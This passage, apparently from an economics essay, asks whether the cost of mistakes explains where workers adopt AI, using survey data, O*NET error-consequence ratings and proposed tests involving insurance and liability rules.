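| Ordering medical tests or procedures | 27.8% | 14.3% |
| Operating office equipment | 18.4% | 4.1% |
| Researching laws and precedents | 27.8% | 50.1% |
| Testing sites or materials for environmental hazards | 8.9% | 37.9% |

Six of the ten tasks where use fell furthest below the prediction involve medicine, compliance or emergencies. Bick and colleagues suggest that regulation, privacy and liability may discourage people from using AI for such tasks. Compliance checks fit the threshold argument especially well, because a check is often the last chance to catch a mistake.

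The other rows fit less well. Few workers use AI to operate office equipment, even though mistakes there usually do little harm. Use in testing for environmental hazards is far above the prediction, and mistakes in that work can be dangerous. A fair test of the threshold argument would have to state in advance which tasks have good checks, because explanations are easy to invent once the results are known. For example, a supporter of the argument could say that lawyers use AI for research because they can check the cases it finds.

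Occupations show a similar mixture. Only 7.6% of receptionists used AI at work, compared with a predicted 54.0%, even though most of a receptionist's mistakes are easy to fix. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may lack technical skills or have little incentive to use AI, and that standard procedures and confidential data may also limit its use.

O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, has a rating that seems ideal for testing the threshold argument. Workers rate how serious the result would usually be if they made a mistake they couldn't easily correct. According to Singulariki's *Consequence of Error*, an online compilation, the average over 894 occupations is 3.03 on a scale from 1 to 5. Family doctors score highest at 4.97, creative writers score 1.57, and short-term substitute teachers score lowest at 1.33.

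Singulariki combines these ratings with data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In occupations rated 3 or higher, people collaborated with Claude in 40.9% of conversations and handed it a task in 28.9%. If the threshold argument is right, people should hand over fewer tasks when errors matter more. Testing this requires the same figures for lower-rated occupations, which the compilation doesn't include.

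Bick and colleagues point out another weakness in the conversation data. Software that sorts conversations by task usually has access to what a person typed but not to their occupation. It puts more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations under editing documents, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task.

Four occupations appear both in Singulariki's figures and among the highest, lowest or most surprising rates of use that Bick and colleagues report.

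| Occupation | Consequence of error (1 to 5) | Workers who use AI at work |
|---|---|---|
| Construction equipment operators | 4.86 | 60.7% |
| Personal financial advisers | 3.1 | 79.7% |
| Chief executives | 3.0 | 79.7% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 1.76 | 11.3% |

Four extreme cases can't establish a trend, but they show the problem with rating whole occupations. A crane or digger can kill someone, so its operator's job gets a high rating, but the operator may use AI only for directions or paperwork. A cleaner's mistakes are usually harmless, but a chatbot can't clean a room. A more useful study would compare tasks that seem equally suited to AI but differ in how much harm a mistake does. Bick and colleagues have published rates of AI use by task, so a researcher would only need to rate the harm from mistakes in each one.

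*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) compares O*NET's ratings of working conditions with AI exposure. The comparison can show whether AI is suited to unpleasant or dangerous occupations, but not whether workers in those occupations use it.

Much of the variation in AI use has little to do with the task. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, the task explained only 11% of the variation in whether a worker used AI for it. Accounting for the individual worker as well raised this to 44%, because some people use AI for many of their tasks and others for none. Among users, those who had started at least six months earlier used AI for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in comparable jobs. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which examines European workplaces, similarly notes that use varies widely between occupations that seem equally suited to AI.

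Some of these personal differences could still reflect error costs, since one worker may have a supervisor who catches mistakes and another may not. In the survey by Besanson and Todeschini, people who relied more on AI at work were less likely to demand greater accuracy there than in their personal lives. This may be because people rely on AI when their work can tolerate its mistakes, or because they become more tolerant as they get used to it, but the survey doesn't show which.

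### Observations that would separate the explanations

A sudden jump in use while skill rises smoothly would be good evidence for a threshold. Suppose a thousand companies use the same software to pay similar invoices, and its measured accuracy rises steadily from 99% to 99.9% over a year. If error costs decide when companies trust it, most of them should start trusting it within a short period, at about the accuracy those costs imply. Use should rise gradually if companies just use the software more as it improves.

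The smooth growth in Claude Code's independence doesn't rule out thresholds, because its users do many kinds of work and would reach their thresholds at different times. The test needs companies that have similar costs, know how accurate the software is, and decide independently, since a fashion for AI could make them all switch at once for no good reason.

Another way to tell is to check whether people adopt AI first for the low-stakes version of a task. A hospital might use AI to translate a drug leaflet for a pharmacist's own reference or for patients. Both uses involve the same text and require the same skill, but they differ in how much harm a mistake could do and how likely someone is to catch it. If the hospital starts both uses at the same time, error costs probably had little influence. If the pharmacist's version comes years earlier, they probably had a lot, unless a rule or a slow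 approval process caused the delay.

Comparing different texts would be less convincing. People may well have used AI to translate menus before contracts, but contracts are also harder to translate.

Changes in who pays for errors would provide the most direct evidence, because they don't affect the system's skill. Insurance is one such change, but it should make little difference when errors are frequent. Suppose a system gets 97% of invoices right, saves $4 on each correct one, and loses $2,000 on each wrong one. A policy that covered all but $100 of each loss would reduce the accuracy needed to break even from 99.8% to about 96%. But the insurer would pay out an average of $57 per invoice, so it would have to charge at least that much, which is far more than the $4 saved on each correct invoice.

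If the threshold argument is right, insurance will increase the use of AI mainly among small firms that face rare, ruinous losses. The small firm in an earlier example saved $4 on each of 10,000 invoices a year but had a one-in-100,000 chance per invoice of losing $300,000 to fraud. If an insurer covered the fraud for $3.50 per invoice, the firm would keep $5,000 a year and no longer risk bankruptcy. If use depended only on skill, insurance would not affect it.

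Liability rules can have the opposite effect by making users pay for harm they currently impose on others. In the earlier example of a lawyer's brief, the expected fine for not checking the citations was $226, less than the $300 cost of checking. If the lawyer also had to pay the opponent $2,000 whenever the court noticed an invented case, the expected penalty would rise to about $407, and checking would be worthwhile.

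If only some courts adopted such a rule, researchers could compare how many invented cases lawyers filed in each group. Lawyers in both groups would have the same AI models, so a drop only in the courts with the rule would show that the cost of errors had changed how lawyers used them. The comparison would have to cover the same months in both groups, because better models would reduce the number of invented cases even if no lawyer became more careful.
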